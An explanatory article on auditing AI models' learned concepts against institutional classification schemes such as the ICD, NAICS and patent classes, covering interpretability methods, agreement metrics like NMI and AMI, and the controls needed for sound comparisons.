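# Institutional classification schemes as yardsticks for the concepts in AI models

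## Classification schemes and model concepts

A classification scheme is a set of named classes, usually arranged in a tree, that an institution maintains along with rules for assigning items to them. Hospitals use one scheme to code diagnoses, statistics agencies use another to sort businesses, and patent offices and libraries have their own. AI models also draw distinctions, for example between kinds of illness when reading clinical notes or kinds of animal when labeling photographs. The training data may supply the names of the classes, but the model learns how to relate them during training. A model concept is a distinction that a model draws, which researchers infer from its outputs or from its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). Researchers have begun to compare model concepts with classification schemes to see whether models group things as experts do.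 The scheme serves as the reference ontology, meaning the standard in the comparison.

### The parts of a scheme

The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, the manual for the current, eleventh revision, defines a classification as "an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive categories" for aggregating data at a fixed level of detail and for a specific purpose.

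A distinct disease may lack its own class in the ICD, because WHO also weighs how often the condition appears in coded records, what the medical specialties know about it, and whether the detail is useful in death statistics or primary care. Two further considerations are closer to bookkeeping than to medicine: whether earlier revisions had the class, and whether the list stays short. Similar considerations affect the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which the United States, Canada and Mexico use to sort businesses. In *North American Industry Classification System* (2021), the US Office of Management and Budget turned down requests for new classes for makers of biobased products and renewable chemicals. The industries were so small that agencies might have been unable to publish figures on them, and a split would have broken existing time series. A language model could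 well have a concept for these manufacturers even though NAICS gives them no class of their own.

Most classes have a parent, the broader class above them. The ICD's published lists allow only one parent per class, so WHO must choose when a class fits under more than one. Oesophageal cancer, for example, fits under both cancers and diseases of the digestive system. WHO accepts both placements as correct and writes that the decision "depends on international agreement and legacy". A priority rule places it under cancers. ICD-11 keeps the alternative parents in an underlying database, but an auditor who scores a model against the published tree will mark the model down for grouping oesophageal cancer with other diseases of the oesophagus.

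A class's parents also carry meaning that its own title leaves out. In the International Patent Classification (IPC), the full title of class H01S 3/094 is "by coherent light". The *Guide to the International Patent Classification* (2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), uses the titles above it to spell the class out as processes or apparatus for exciting lasers, using optical pumping, by coherent light. A researcher who gives a model only the classes' own titles is therefore testing it on incomplete descriptions.

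Classification schemes vary more in exclusivity than the definition suggests. In the ICD, a given condition belongs in one class, although a patient with several conditions gets several codes. Under the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), an extension of the IPC, examiners must classify every inventive feature, so one patent typically carries several symbols (Bodawala, Krause and Koval, 2016, training slides from the US patent office). Two patents can therefore share one class while their other classes are far apart, and a patent may have no single class.

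Any classification scheme meant to cover everything needs residual classes for whatever is left over. ICD-11 reserves the final letter Y for "other specified" and Z for "unspecified", and newer parts of the IPC end with a group numbered 99/00 for subject matter that no other group covers. The members of an "other" class may have nothing in common except that they fitted nowhere else. An "unspecified" class describes how much the doctor wrote down rather than the disease itself. It would be strange to expect a model to form a unified concept of either kind of class.

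Assignment rules can override the plain meaning of a class title. The IPC has a class for card tables and "tables for other games", but WIPO directs examiners to put billiard tables in a different class, in another part of the tree. Someone who knew all about billiards but hadn't learned this rule would choose the wrong class.

### Who maintains the schemes, and what for

The schemes differ in age and size. The ninth revision of the ICD took effect in 1979, the tenth in 1993 and the eleventh in 2022, according to WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*. The research economist O’Kray-Murphy writes that the United States classified businesses with the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) until NAICS replaced it in 1997. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, still uses SIC codes to decide which of its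 offices reviews a company's filings, according to HL7's *NamingSystem sic*, an entry in a register of coding systems. The European Patent Office (EPO) and its US counterpart launched the CPC in 2013. It has about 250,000 entries, according to EPO's *Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC)*.

Library schemes typically have fewer classes than schemes for specialised databases, according to the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO). The American Library Association (ALA) says the Library of Congress Classification starts from 21 basic classes.

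| Scheme | Maintainer | Main purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | World Health Organization | Statistics on death and illness; billing and payment | WHO |
| SIC | US government, until NAICS replaced it | Economic statistics; now also routing company filings to reviewers | O’Kray-Murphy; HL7 |
| NAICS | US Office of Management and Budget, with the Canadian and Mexican statistics agencies | Economic statistics | OMB |
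| CPC | European Patent Office and US Patent and Trademark Office | Search for prior art (earlier inventions that bear on whether a new one is novel) | EPO |
| Dewey Decimal Classification | OCLC, a library organisation | Shelving and retrieval | ALA; ISKO |
| Library of Congress Classification | Library of Congress | Shelving and retrieval, at first for that library's own collection | ALA; ISKO |

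A classification scheme's purpose shapes its classes. NAICS groups industries by similar production processes, as the Census Bureau explains, so two firms that compete for the same customers can land in different classes if they make their goods differently. This grouping suits statisticians, and OMB maintains NAICS "solely for statistical purposes"; the needs of other users "play no role in its development or revision". OMB forbids a federal agency to use NAICS in a regulatory, administrative or tax programme until the agency's head has determined that the definitions suit that programme.

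Agencies use NAICS anyway, and then adjust it. For each industry, the US Small Business Administration (SBA) sets the size below which a firm counts as small. In August 2026 it proposed merging its nearly 1,000 size categories into 338 broader groups, and complained of "overly narrow industry classifications" (SBA, 2026). This is the opposite of the complaint from the makers of renewable chemicals, who found NAICS too coarse.

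WHO likewise calls the ICD practical "rather than a purely theoretical classification". Some chapters group diseases by cause, others by site in the body or the circumstances of onset. This arrangement comes from a proposal by the 19th-century statistician William Farr. WHO concedes that it is arbitrary in some ways but holds that it has served epidemiology better than any alternative tested. CDC, the US public health agency, notes in *International Classification of Diseases (ICD)* that a new revision usually causes major disruptions in the time series of death statistics. A maintainer can therefore have good reason to leave a class where it is long after experts have stopped thinking in those terms.

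### The scheme and the labels that people assign

A classification scheme is distinct from the codes that people assign to particular patients, companies or patents. WHO calls the set of categories the "classification" and the choice of a category for a given case "coding". Most comparisons with AI models use both, because researchers need coded examples to test the model on. Errors in either can affect the comparison.

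A model may disagree with a company's SEC industry code (SIC code) because the code is outdated. A company can move into a different business, and its code may then need changing. *SIC Codes* (2023), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, explains how a company asks the SEC for a new code, and adds that the instructions on the SEC's own website were out of date. Until the SEC changes the code, a model that reads the company's current description may group it with its present competitors and disagree with the label on file, even if the scheme has a suitable class for the new business.

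Labels also differ in how specific they are. Under WIPO's rules, patent offices without the expertise to classify in detail may stop at the main groups of the IPC, so one office could give an invention a broader label than another office does.

The comparison doesn't require an AI model. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to an image classifier's predictions and to the diagnosis codes that people had assigned to hospital notes. In the hospital case, a mismatch means that the coders' habits differ from the scheme, and a model trained on those notes would learn the same habits.

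### Where researchers look for a model's concepts

Nobody can read a concept directly off a model. Researchers look in four places, and each gives a different kind of evidence.

A model that chooses among fixed options gives each option a probability. Boggust and colleagues treat these probabilities as a proxy for the model's concepts, assuming that a model confuses things it represents as similar. A model that has learned the human category of fruit should mistake apples for other fruit more often than for motorcycles. The approach works without access to the model's internals, but it requires many cases, since a single blurred photograph can spread the probabilities for reasons unrelated to concepts. It also covers only the options the model is given.

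An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model uses to represent a text, image or piece of code. The numbers work as coordinates, and training tends to place similar items close together. Researchers can embed company descriptions, for example, and check whether near neighbours share an industry code. But closeness combines every kind of similarity, so two descriptions might be close because the firms do the same work or because the same law firm drafted both.

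A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal representations to detect one concept they have named in advance. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents a text, the probe computes the weighted sum *w·x + b* and detects the concept when the result passes a threshold. It learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation with 113 such yes-or-no tasks, including whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Because a probe can pick out a single direction and ignore the rest, it may find a class that distances between embeddings don't reveal. A successful probe shows only that the representations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

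Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the other end, with no list of concepts. The individual units of a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things at once, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the model's activations *x* as a new list *z*, often a longer one, in which all but a few entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list as *x̂*. In one common version, training minimizes

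‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes large or numerous active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Another version keeps only the *K* largest entries. Each entry of *z* is a feature. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share, or have a language model do so. One feature that Peng and colleagues reproduce is active on passages about the Byzantine Empire, in French and Spanish as well as English.

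SAEs have a mixed record. In the evaluation with 113 tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's representations, even when data were scarce or noisy. A plausible reason, given by Peng and colleagues, is that an SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original representation. They argue that the value of SAEs lies in discovering concepts nobody thought to specify, though they acknowledge some newer successes with known concepts.

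This suggests that a probe is better for testing whether a model distinguishes a particular class in a scheme such as the ICD, while an SAE is more useful for finding out how the model divides up disease without being given the scheme. With an SAE, the list of concepts comes from the model and the researcher looks for matches in the scheme afterwards, and some features may match none of its classes.

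### Naming a class and organizing concepts

Boggust and colleagues show how much we miss if we test a model only by whether it names the right class. They studied an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, which its makers sorted into 20 broader groups. For three test images, the model's probabilities showed about the same uncertainty, with roughly 60 percent on one class and 20 percent on each of two others.

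For the first image, all three candidates were kinds of tree, so the group "trees" got about 100 percent in total and only the species was uncertain. For the second, the candidates were shark, whale and dolphin. CIFAR-100 follows biology and puts sharks with the fish and the other two with the aquatic mammals. Suppose the 60 percent went to shark, and the animal was a shark. A test of naming would count the answer as correct, but at the group level the model is still split, with 60 percent on fish and 40 percent on aquatic mammals. It seems to have formed a group of large grey things in the sea, which is reasonable to learn from small pictures but does not match the scheme.

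For the third image, the model answered correctly but spread its probability over three unrelated groups, including fruit and vegetables and large plant-eating animals, possibly because elephants and mushrooms are both grey. A model can also give the wrong name while staying within the scheme's groups, as when it calls an oak a maple. Boggust and colleagues built their method, abstraction alignment, on this difference between naming correctly and staying within the groups. It adds up a model's probabilities along a scheme's tree to see whether the model's uncertainty stays within the scheme's classes.

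### Why auditors want an outside standard

Many auditors have judged a model's groupings by eye. Boggust and colleagues object that nobody else can check such a judgment, and that only people with deep knowledge of the field, such as medical specialists or chess grandmasters, can make it. A scheme such as the ICD is written down, so others can check the comparison. It also covers its whole domain, so the audit includes conditions that no single specialist would think to ask about.

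Institutional schemes also come from someone other than the auditor. Someone who creates categories after seeing a model's output can unintentionally choose ones that make the model look good or bad. WHO defined the ICD's classes without any particular model in mind. This only partly protects against bias, because the auditor still chooses the scheme, the revision and the level of detail, and decides how to map the model's outputs to the classes.

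The main worry about using these schemes as yardsticks is that institutions built them to count deaths, pay hospitals, publish economic statistics, find earlier patents or shelve books. A model that differs from a scheme may therefore have learned something false, or something true that the scheme's makers had no reason to record.

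## How agreement between a model and a scheme is measured

Researchers usually express agreement between a model and a classification scheme as a number. How they compute it depends on what they took from the model. Some measures use the probabilities a model gives to named options, while others use clusters of embeddings or SAE features. Most of them can be well above zero even for a model that has learned nothing about the scheme, so a raw score means little without a baseline.

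### Adding up probabilities along the tree

Abstraction alignment measures agreement using a model's probabilities. The researcher first represents the scheme as a graph that links each class to its broader classes. A class may have several broader classes, but no chain of links may lead from a class back to itself.

Next, the researcher maps every option the model can choose to a class in the graph. This is trivial for CIFAR-100, because the classifier's 100 options are the scheme's lowest classes. A language model chooses among words or parts of words, so Boggust and colleagues looked up the closest definition for each in WordNet, a database that links English words to more general ones.

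The model then processes one item, such as a photograph, and the researcher writes each probability beside its class. Working up from the bottom level, the researcher gives each class the sum of its children's values plus any probability of its own. The value for flowers, for example, is the combined probability of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. If a class has two parents that share an ancestor, the published pseudocode would count its probability twice at that ancestor, and an auditor would have to correct for this.

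Boggust and colleagues compute three metrics from these values. Abstraction match is the amount of uncertainty that disappears one level up. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *v* log₂ *v*

where the *v* are the values of all classes at one level. Entropy is 0 when the model puts everything on one class and 1 bit when it splits evenly between two. Over *n* items, the match between a fine level and a broader one is

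*M* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*H*ᵢ(fine) − *H*ᵢ(broad)]

If a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three classes, the entropy is 1.37 bits, and the match depends entirely on which of those classes share a parent.

| Classes that share a parent | Values one level up | Entropy one level up (bits) | Match (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 | 0 | 1.37 |
| The 0.6 and one 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
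| The two 0.2s | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.37 | 0 |

The photograph with three kinds of tree belongs in the top row. The photograph that might show a shark, a whale or a dolphin scores 0.40 if the classifier ranks the shark highest and 0.65 if it ranks the whale highest, because whales and dolphins share a parent. The score doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a wrong answer can still count as a full match.

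Subgraph preference compares two regions of the graph, such as all occupations more specific than "journalist" and all those more general. It is the share of items for which the highest value in region *a* is larger than the highest value in region *b*:

*P*(*a*, *b*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[max of *v*ᵢ in *a* > max of *v*ᵢ in *b*]

The bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Summing upward always gives a general class at least as high a value as any of its subclasses, so Boggust and colleagues use the model's original probabilities when they score language models this way. A region with many classes also has more chances to contain the highest value.

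Concept co-confusion picks out pairs of classes between which the model often divides its probability. For classes *k* and *l* it is

*C*(*k*, *l*) = Σᵢ *H*(*v*ᵢₖ, *v*ᵢₗ) / Σᵢ *H*(0.5, 0.5)

On a single item, values of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.97, and values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. A class and its parent will always score high, so only unrelated pairs are interesting. The formula does not rescale the two values to add up to 1, so a class with a value of 0.37 scores 0.53 when paired with a class with a value of 0. Anyone who reuses the metric should check that both classes in a high-scoring pair received some probability.

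### Results for an image classifier and five language models

Boggust and colleagues tried the method on ResNet20, a small image-recognition network that was trained on CIFAR-100 and classifies 67.7 percent of the test images correctly. They counted a decision as fitting the hierarchy if the model was confident in one class, or became confident in one broader group after the summing. Nearly half of all decisions fit, but only 18 percent of mistakes did. Decisions that fit were therefore wrong about one time in eight, compared with about half the time for those that didn't. In almost a quarter of all decisions, and in half of the mistakes, the model's confidence was split among at least four separate concepts.

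Most of this classifier's errors are therefore more serious than picking the wrong kind of tree. But I am less sure that staying within the hierarchy makes a decision reliable.

Decisions with high confidence in a single class count as fitting the hierarchy, and confident classifiers are usually more accurate whichever hierarchy is applied.

The results for particular groups are more informative. On images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74 percent of the model's uncertainty disappears at the parent class, "people". The model often can't distinguish between these five classes, but its guesses mostly stay within the group. Agreement is also high for trees. It is low for "medium mammals" and "non-insect invertebrates", perhaps because body size and biology are hard to learn from pictures 32 pixels wide. It is also low for "vehicles 2", but there the scheme itself is a likely cause. Every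 group in CIFAR-100 must contain exactly five classes, so its makers divided vehicles arbitrarily into two groups.

The language-model test used S-TEST, a benchmark of sentences with a blank for a person's occupation or birthplace, or for a place's location. Each blank has one specific and one general answer, such as Alberta and Canada for the location of the Lake Louise ski resort. The original benchmark compares only the probabilities a model gives to these two answers. Boggust and colleagues used WordNet as the scheme, which let them compare every more specific answer with every more general one. For occupations, this covered over 1,500 concepts on nine levels. They tested two versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and GPT-2, all from 2018 and 2019. The results for two of these five models show that the choice of comparison matters.

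| Model and task | Prefers the listed specific answer to the listed general one | Prefers any specific answer to any general one | Prefers any correct answer to any wrong one of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, occupation | 72% | 82% | 1% |
| BERT-large, location | 42% | 97% | 27% |
| BERT-large, birthplace | 57% | over 99% | 26% |
| GPT-2, occupation | 57% | 52% | 17% |
| GPT-2, location | 48% | 45% | 13% |
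| GPT-2, birthplace | 60% | 98% | 20% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers and that the older comparison hid this. That holds for the BERT and RoBERTa models, but GPT-2 shows no such preference on occupations or locations. Some of the change may also come from the different numbers of candidates on each side. Candidate numbers may also affect the last column, where a handful of correct answers compete with every other occupation or place in the data. A figure of 1 percent there is less bad than it sounds, because the model fails whenever it gives even one of those many wrong answers a higher probability than all the correct ones.

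The method was more persuasive on single answers. For the musician Push Button, one model answered "photographer". The benchmark's answer was "composer", so it would count this as a plain error. The sums showed that all of the model's probability was on kinds of artist. One of the three language-model researchers who tried the tool suggested that a system could give the most specific answer whose summed probability passes some threshold, and answer "artist" when no single kind of artist does. The researchers also found high co-confusion between lawyers and painters, which they suspected came from the training data.

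The method reveals little where a model is confidently correct, as Boggust and colleagues acknowledge. If a classifier puts 0.98 on oak and 0.01 each on maple and pine, the entropy is only 0.16 bits, and the match can't exceed that however well the model represents the relationships among trees. The more accurate a model is on a test, the less uncertainty there is to analyze. Boggust and colleagues suggest using internal representations instead, which requires other measures.

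### Comparing whole groupings

A researcher can use a clustering algorithm to group items with nearby embeddings, then compare the clusters with the scheme's classes. The clusters have no names, so the comparison can't rely on matching labels.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) does this. Let *U* be the clusters and *V* the scheme's classes, for the same items. *H*(*U*) and *H*(*V*) are entropies again, computed this time from the share of items in each group, and *H*(*U*, *V*) is the entropy of the combined grouping, in which two items belong together only if they share both cluster and class. Then

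*I*(*U*; *V*) = *H*(*U*) + *H*(*V*) − *H*(*U*, *V*)

NMI = *I*(*U*; *V*) / ½[*H*(*U*) + *H*(*V*)]

The mutual information *I* is the number of bits saved in stating an item's class by already knowing its cluster. Dividing *I* by the average of the class and cluster entropies gives a score between 0 and 1. This average is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library (*sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score*), but other denominators exist, so two published scores are comparable only if they used the same denominator.

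NMI has a serious flaw in that a clustering that groups nothing can still score well above zero. Suppose a scheme divides 1,000 items into ten equal classes, and a model puts each item in its own cluster. An item's cluster then determines its class, so the mutual information equals the full entropy of the scheme, log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The entropy of the clustering is log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. The mean of the two entropies is 6.64 bits, so NMI is 3.32 / 6.64 = 0.50. With only 100 items, one-item clusters would score 0.67.

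Less extreme cases show the same bias. scikit-learn's *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation* assigns 1,000 items at random to ten classes and, separately, to between 2 and 100 clusters. The unadjusted scores rise with the number of clusters, even though the groupings are meaningless. An auditor who picks the cluster count with the highest NMI will therefore tend to use too many clusters.

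The usual remedy is to subtract what chance would give. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is

AMI = (*I* − *E*[*I*]) / (½[*H*(*U*) + *H*(*V*)] − *E*[*I*])

where *E*[*I*] is the average mutual information over random assignments that keep the size of every cluster and class. In the example with 1,000 single-item clusters, any reshuffling gives the same 3.32 bits, so the numerator is zero and so is the score. Identical groupings still score 1.

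The adjusted Rand index (ARI) applies the same kind of correction to the share of all pairs of items that the two groupings either both put together or both keep apart. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend ARI when the reference has large classes of equal size, and AMI when the classes are unequal and some are small. Hospital diagnoses and industries are very unevenly distributed, so AMI will usually be the better choice for the schemes discussed here.

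Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, think AMI is still imperfect because its random assignments mostly look nothing like the groupings people compare in practice, so it subtracts the wrong amount. They propose a "reduced" mutual information that also accounts for the information needed to describe how the two groupings overlap. In their tests on artificial networks with known communities, standard NMI often gave the best score to an algorithm setting that found far too many groups, and the reduced measure did not. AMI and the reduced measure gave fairly similar results, so replacing NMI with either one matters more than which one is chosen.

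Their other proposal, to divide the mutual information by the entropy of the reference alone, is more useful for comparing a model with a scheme because the score then depends on direction. Suppose a model sorts 27 items into nine groups of three, and the scheme merges these into three groups of nine. With the scheme as the reference, the score is 1, because the model's groups completely determine the scheme's classes. With the model as the reference, the score is 0.5, because the scheme's classes supply only half of the information about the model's groups. Ordinary NMI is 0.67 either way, and that figure alone can't distinguish a model that divides its subject more finely from one that has put items in the wrong places. The correction for chance is even more necessary for the directional score than for NMI, because without it, 1,000 single-item clusters score a perfect 1.

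All these measures assume that each item has exactly one class, so they don't fit patents with several classification symbols or patients with several diagnoses. An auditor who keeps only the first code is measuring agreement with that code rather than with the full set the item was assigned.

### Distance in the tree

NMI and its relatives also ignore the tree. Mixing oaks with maples costs as much as mixing oaks with motorcycles. A simple way to bring the tree back in is to count the links between two classes by way of their closest shared ancestor:

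*d*(*a*, *b*) = depth(*a*) + depth(*b*) − 2 × depth(closest shared ancestor)

In the CIFAR-100 class hierarchy, oak and maple are 2 links apart, and oak and motorcycle are 4. One can average this distance over a model's errors or weight it by the model's probabilities. If the right answer in the earlier example is the class with probability 0.6, the expected distance is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 links for the photograph of the tree and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the photograph of the shark. One can also check whether classes that are far apart in the hierarchy tend to have embeddings that are far apart in the model.

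The number of links between two classes depends partly on how finely the scheme's makers divided the subject. If they divided one subject into seven levels and another into three, classes in the first will look further apart, whatever the real differences between them. Where a scheme allows each class only one parent, the distance also depends on which parent was chosen, as with oesophageal cancer in the ICD. In CIFAR-100, by contrast, distances barely vary, since different classes can only be 2 or 4 links apart and about 96 percent of pairs are 4 apart. Tree distance is therefore most useful for comparing two models on the same scheme, and least useful for comparing one model's results across different parts of a scheme.

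### Matching features to classes

With an SAE, the natural question is whether some feature is active on the items in a class and silent on the rest. Let *F* be the set of items on which the feature is active and *A* the set of items in the class. Precision is the share of *F* that lies in *A*, and recall is the share of *A* that lies in *F*. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

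Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show trees, and a feature is active on 80 photographs, of which 60 show trees. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. This is well above the 0.18 that a feature active on every photograph would score. If the class covered half the photographs, however, the always-active feature would also score 0.67, so F1 scores for common and rare classes cannot be compared directly.

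Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used F1 to interpret features of GPT-2 Small as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Any feature perfectly matches the set of sentences on which it is active, so they accepted only sets that people had defined in advance, such as all sentences in which Mary receives the object. Many features had an F1 score above 0.8.

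They also used the labels to build a dictionary of concepts that would show what a good result looks like. The vector for "Mary receives" is the average activation over sentences in which Mary receives the object, minus the average over all sentences. To test such vectors, they took a sentence in which John was the recipient, subtracted John's vector from the model's activations, added Mary's, and checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did with activations from the corresponding sentence about Mary. They tested SAEs on the same edit by removing one feature and adding another. The basic type of SAE did much worse than the labelled vectors. Newer types came close, at least when the researchers could pick the features that worked best for each edit, but these SAEs had trained on sentences of this kind. Basic SAEs trained on general text did worse still.

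An auditor could build the same sort of dictionary for a scheme, with one vector for each class, to help locate failures. If even the labelled vector for a class has no effect, the part of the model examined probably doesn't represent that class in this simple form, so the SAE is not at fault for missing it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because the researcher still chooses the concepts.

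Matching each class to a single feature may be too strict, because an SAE can split a concept across several features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore match up to three features to each label. They pick the feature that best fits the labelled items, set aside the items that feature covers, and pick the next feature to fit the rest. They stop early if F1 no longer improves. An item counts as covered if any of the chosen features is active on it.

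This "any of them" rule suits a hierarchy, because separate features for oaks, pines and willows would together cover "trees". It suits combined properties less well, such as the striped belly of a bird, an example that Klotz and colleagues use to motivate the rule. A feature for stripes and a feature for bellies would also cover birds with striped wings and birds with plain bellies. For a class such as "optical pumping by coherent light", where several conditions must hold at once, an auditor would want a rule that requires all the features to be active.

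Sets of up to three features fitted the labels better than single features did, both on bird photographs with labelled attributes and on everyday scenes with labelled objects. Linear probes trained on the same embeddings fitted them much better than these sets did, so the model contained much labelled information that did not appear as individual features.

Klotz and colleagues then checked whether the matched features responded to the attribute itself. They used an image-editing model to change one thing in a photograph, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and looked at whether the features for "spotted" switched on and those for "plain" switched off. For one common type of SAE, the match with the bird labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A feature can match a label because it tracks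 something that usually accompanies the attribute, like the background, so there is good reason to distrust a high F1 that hasn't been checked with edited images.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, ask a geometric version of the question. They take directions for human-labelled concepts from a concept bottleneck model, a model that has to predict labelled concepts before it gives its final answer. Each SAE feature also has a direction. If one may add these directions together in any positive amounts, the points one can reach form a cone. For a labelled direction *v* and SAE directions *D*, they look for weights *α* ≥ 0 that minimize

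‖*v* − *α*ᵀ*D*‖² + λ‖*α*‖₁

where the second term favors small weights and few features. Coverage is the total squared length of the reconstructed directions divided by that of the labelled ones, so a value near 1 should mean that the SAE contains the human concepts.

An untrained SAE can have higher coverage than a trained one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the image model DINOv2, coverage was 0.01 for a trained SAE and 0.87 for an untrained one. The untrained SAE had higher coverage in all six combinations of model and dataset. Its directions are random and widely spread, so some positive combination of them comes close to almost any direction. Rocchi and colleagues recommend reading coverage together with other metrics, such as *R*², the share of variation in the labelled concepts that a linear formula can predict from the SAE's features. On ImageNet with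 DINOv2, *R*² was 0.77 for the trained SAE and 0.27 for the untrained one. *R*² also needs to be compared with an untrained SAE's score, because that score can be high too. On the bird photographs with another image model, it was 0.96 for the trained SAE and 0.85 for the untrained one.

### Controls for an audit

The obvious control for abstraction match and tree distance is a shuffled hierarchy. The auditor keeps the shape of the tree, assigns the classes to random places in it, and computes the score again. Merging classes can never increase entropy, so even a nonsensical hierarchy scores above zero on average. With 20 random groups of five classes, as in CIFAR-100, the photograph with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would have an average match of about 0.07 bits out of 1.37. With two random groups of 50, the average would be about 0.76 bits, more than half of the total. The 74 percent for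 "people" is therefore far above chance, but a similar figure at the top of a scheme with very few main divisions might not be. A rival hierarchy is a harder test than a shuffled one. If a tree based on visual similarity accounts for the classifier's confusions better than the biological tree does, the model has learned a different order from the biological one.

For features, the equivalent is a set of random features of the same size. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that the scores of untrained SAEs rise with dictionary size, so they subtract the untrained score from the trained one. They also applied their controls to other researchers' measures. A measure of whether each feature responds to a single kind of image barely differed between trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations, and a measure of whether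 items keep the same neighbors was higher for the untrained SAE. Choosing the best feature on one half of the items and scoring it on the other half also helps.

An untrained SAE still receives the activations of a trained model, so this control isolates only what the SAE adds. Measuring what the model adds requires a much simpler description of the same items. For text, word counts are enough. The auditor counts how often each word occurs in each document, clusters or classifies the documents by those counts, and scores the result in the same way. If a company's description and the title of its industry class both contain the word "restaurant", a model can agree with the scheme without having a concept of a restaurant. For photographs, the auditor could use average color. This would be worth trying on CIFAR-100, where Boggust and colleagues found that the classifier often relied on visual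 properties such as color.

Human agreement gives the other end of the scale. Two trained people who code the same records will disagree on some of them, and the auditor should score one person's codes against the other's with the measure used for the model. A common statistic for this is Cohen's kappa, which Romano and colleagues note is closely connected to ARI:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

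If two coders agree on 80 percent of records and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.6. A model that reaches 0.6 against one of those coders has done about as well as the other coder, so its remaining disagreements are weak evidence that its concepts differ from the scheme.

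## WordNet and ImageNet: hierarchy and level of detail

WordNet and ImageNet make a good baseline because little depends on how they classify things. No agency administers either one, and nobody is paid or taxed according to their classes. WordNet places *corgi* under *dog* and, further up, *animal*. The standard version of ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes of photographs from WordNet. If AI models formed nothing like these hierarchies, there would be little point in checking the models against disease codes or patent classes.

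### Parents, children and right angles

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *ℓ*, and stores another list, *g*, for each word in its vocabulary. The higher the dot product *ℓ·g*, the more likely that word is to come next. For example, the difference in log-probability between "dog" and "eagle" is *ℓ*·(*g*(dog) − *g*(eagle)).

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what a vector for "animal" would have to look like in this arrangement. Adding it to *ℓ* should make animal words more likely without favoring one animal over another. The gap between "dog" and "eagle" must then stay the same, so the animal vector must have the same product with both words, and with every other animal word. A push towards "animal" should also leave the odds between mammals and birds alone. The animal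 vector must therefore be at right angles (orthogonal) to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It must also be orthogonal to whatever "mammal" adds to "animal":

*animal* · (*mammal* − *animal*) = 0

where each word stands for its vector.

A child vector is its parent vector plus a new component. Only this component, not the whole child vector, is at right angles to the parent. For example, animal could be (1, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0) and bird (1, 0, 1). Subtracting animal from mammal leaves (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to animal. Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain the animal vector. On this scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

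Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They used the 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes in WordNet that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each class from 70 percent of its words, then checked it against the other 30 percent. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the class and 0 for all other words. The held-out nouns averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the stored vectors among the words, the scores of held-out members fell to about 0. Results with LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

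Pushing the model from "plant" towards "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptiles over mammals changed by only −0.06 on average. The standard deviation for mammal and reptile pairs was 1.2, so the push did favor some animals over others. The size of each shift depends only on stored vectors and is the same for every text, so this tests the vocabulary's geometry more than what the model writes.

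Park and colleagues tested the orthogonality with two controls. The cosine between a parent and what its child adds was close to 0 across WordNet, as predicted, and far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random class. That control is weaker than it looks, because subtracting an unrelated vector from anything leaves a result that points away from the unrelated vector. Shuffling the word vectors was more informative. At first the shuffled vectors also gave cosines near 0, because every word on the mammal list is also on the animal list. The researchers then estimated each class from its own random 70 percent of words, so the mammal words were no longer all among the animal words. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors and moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

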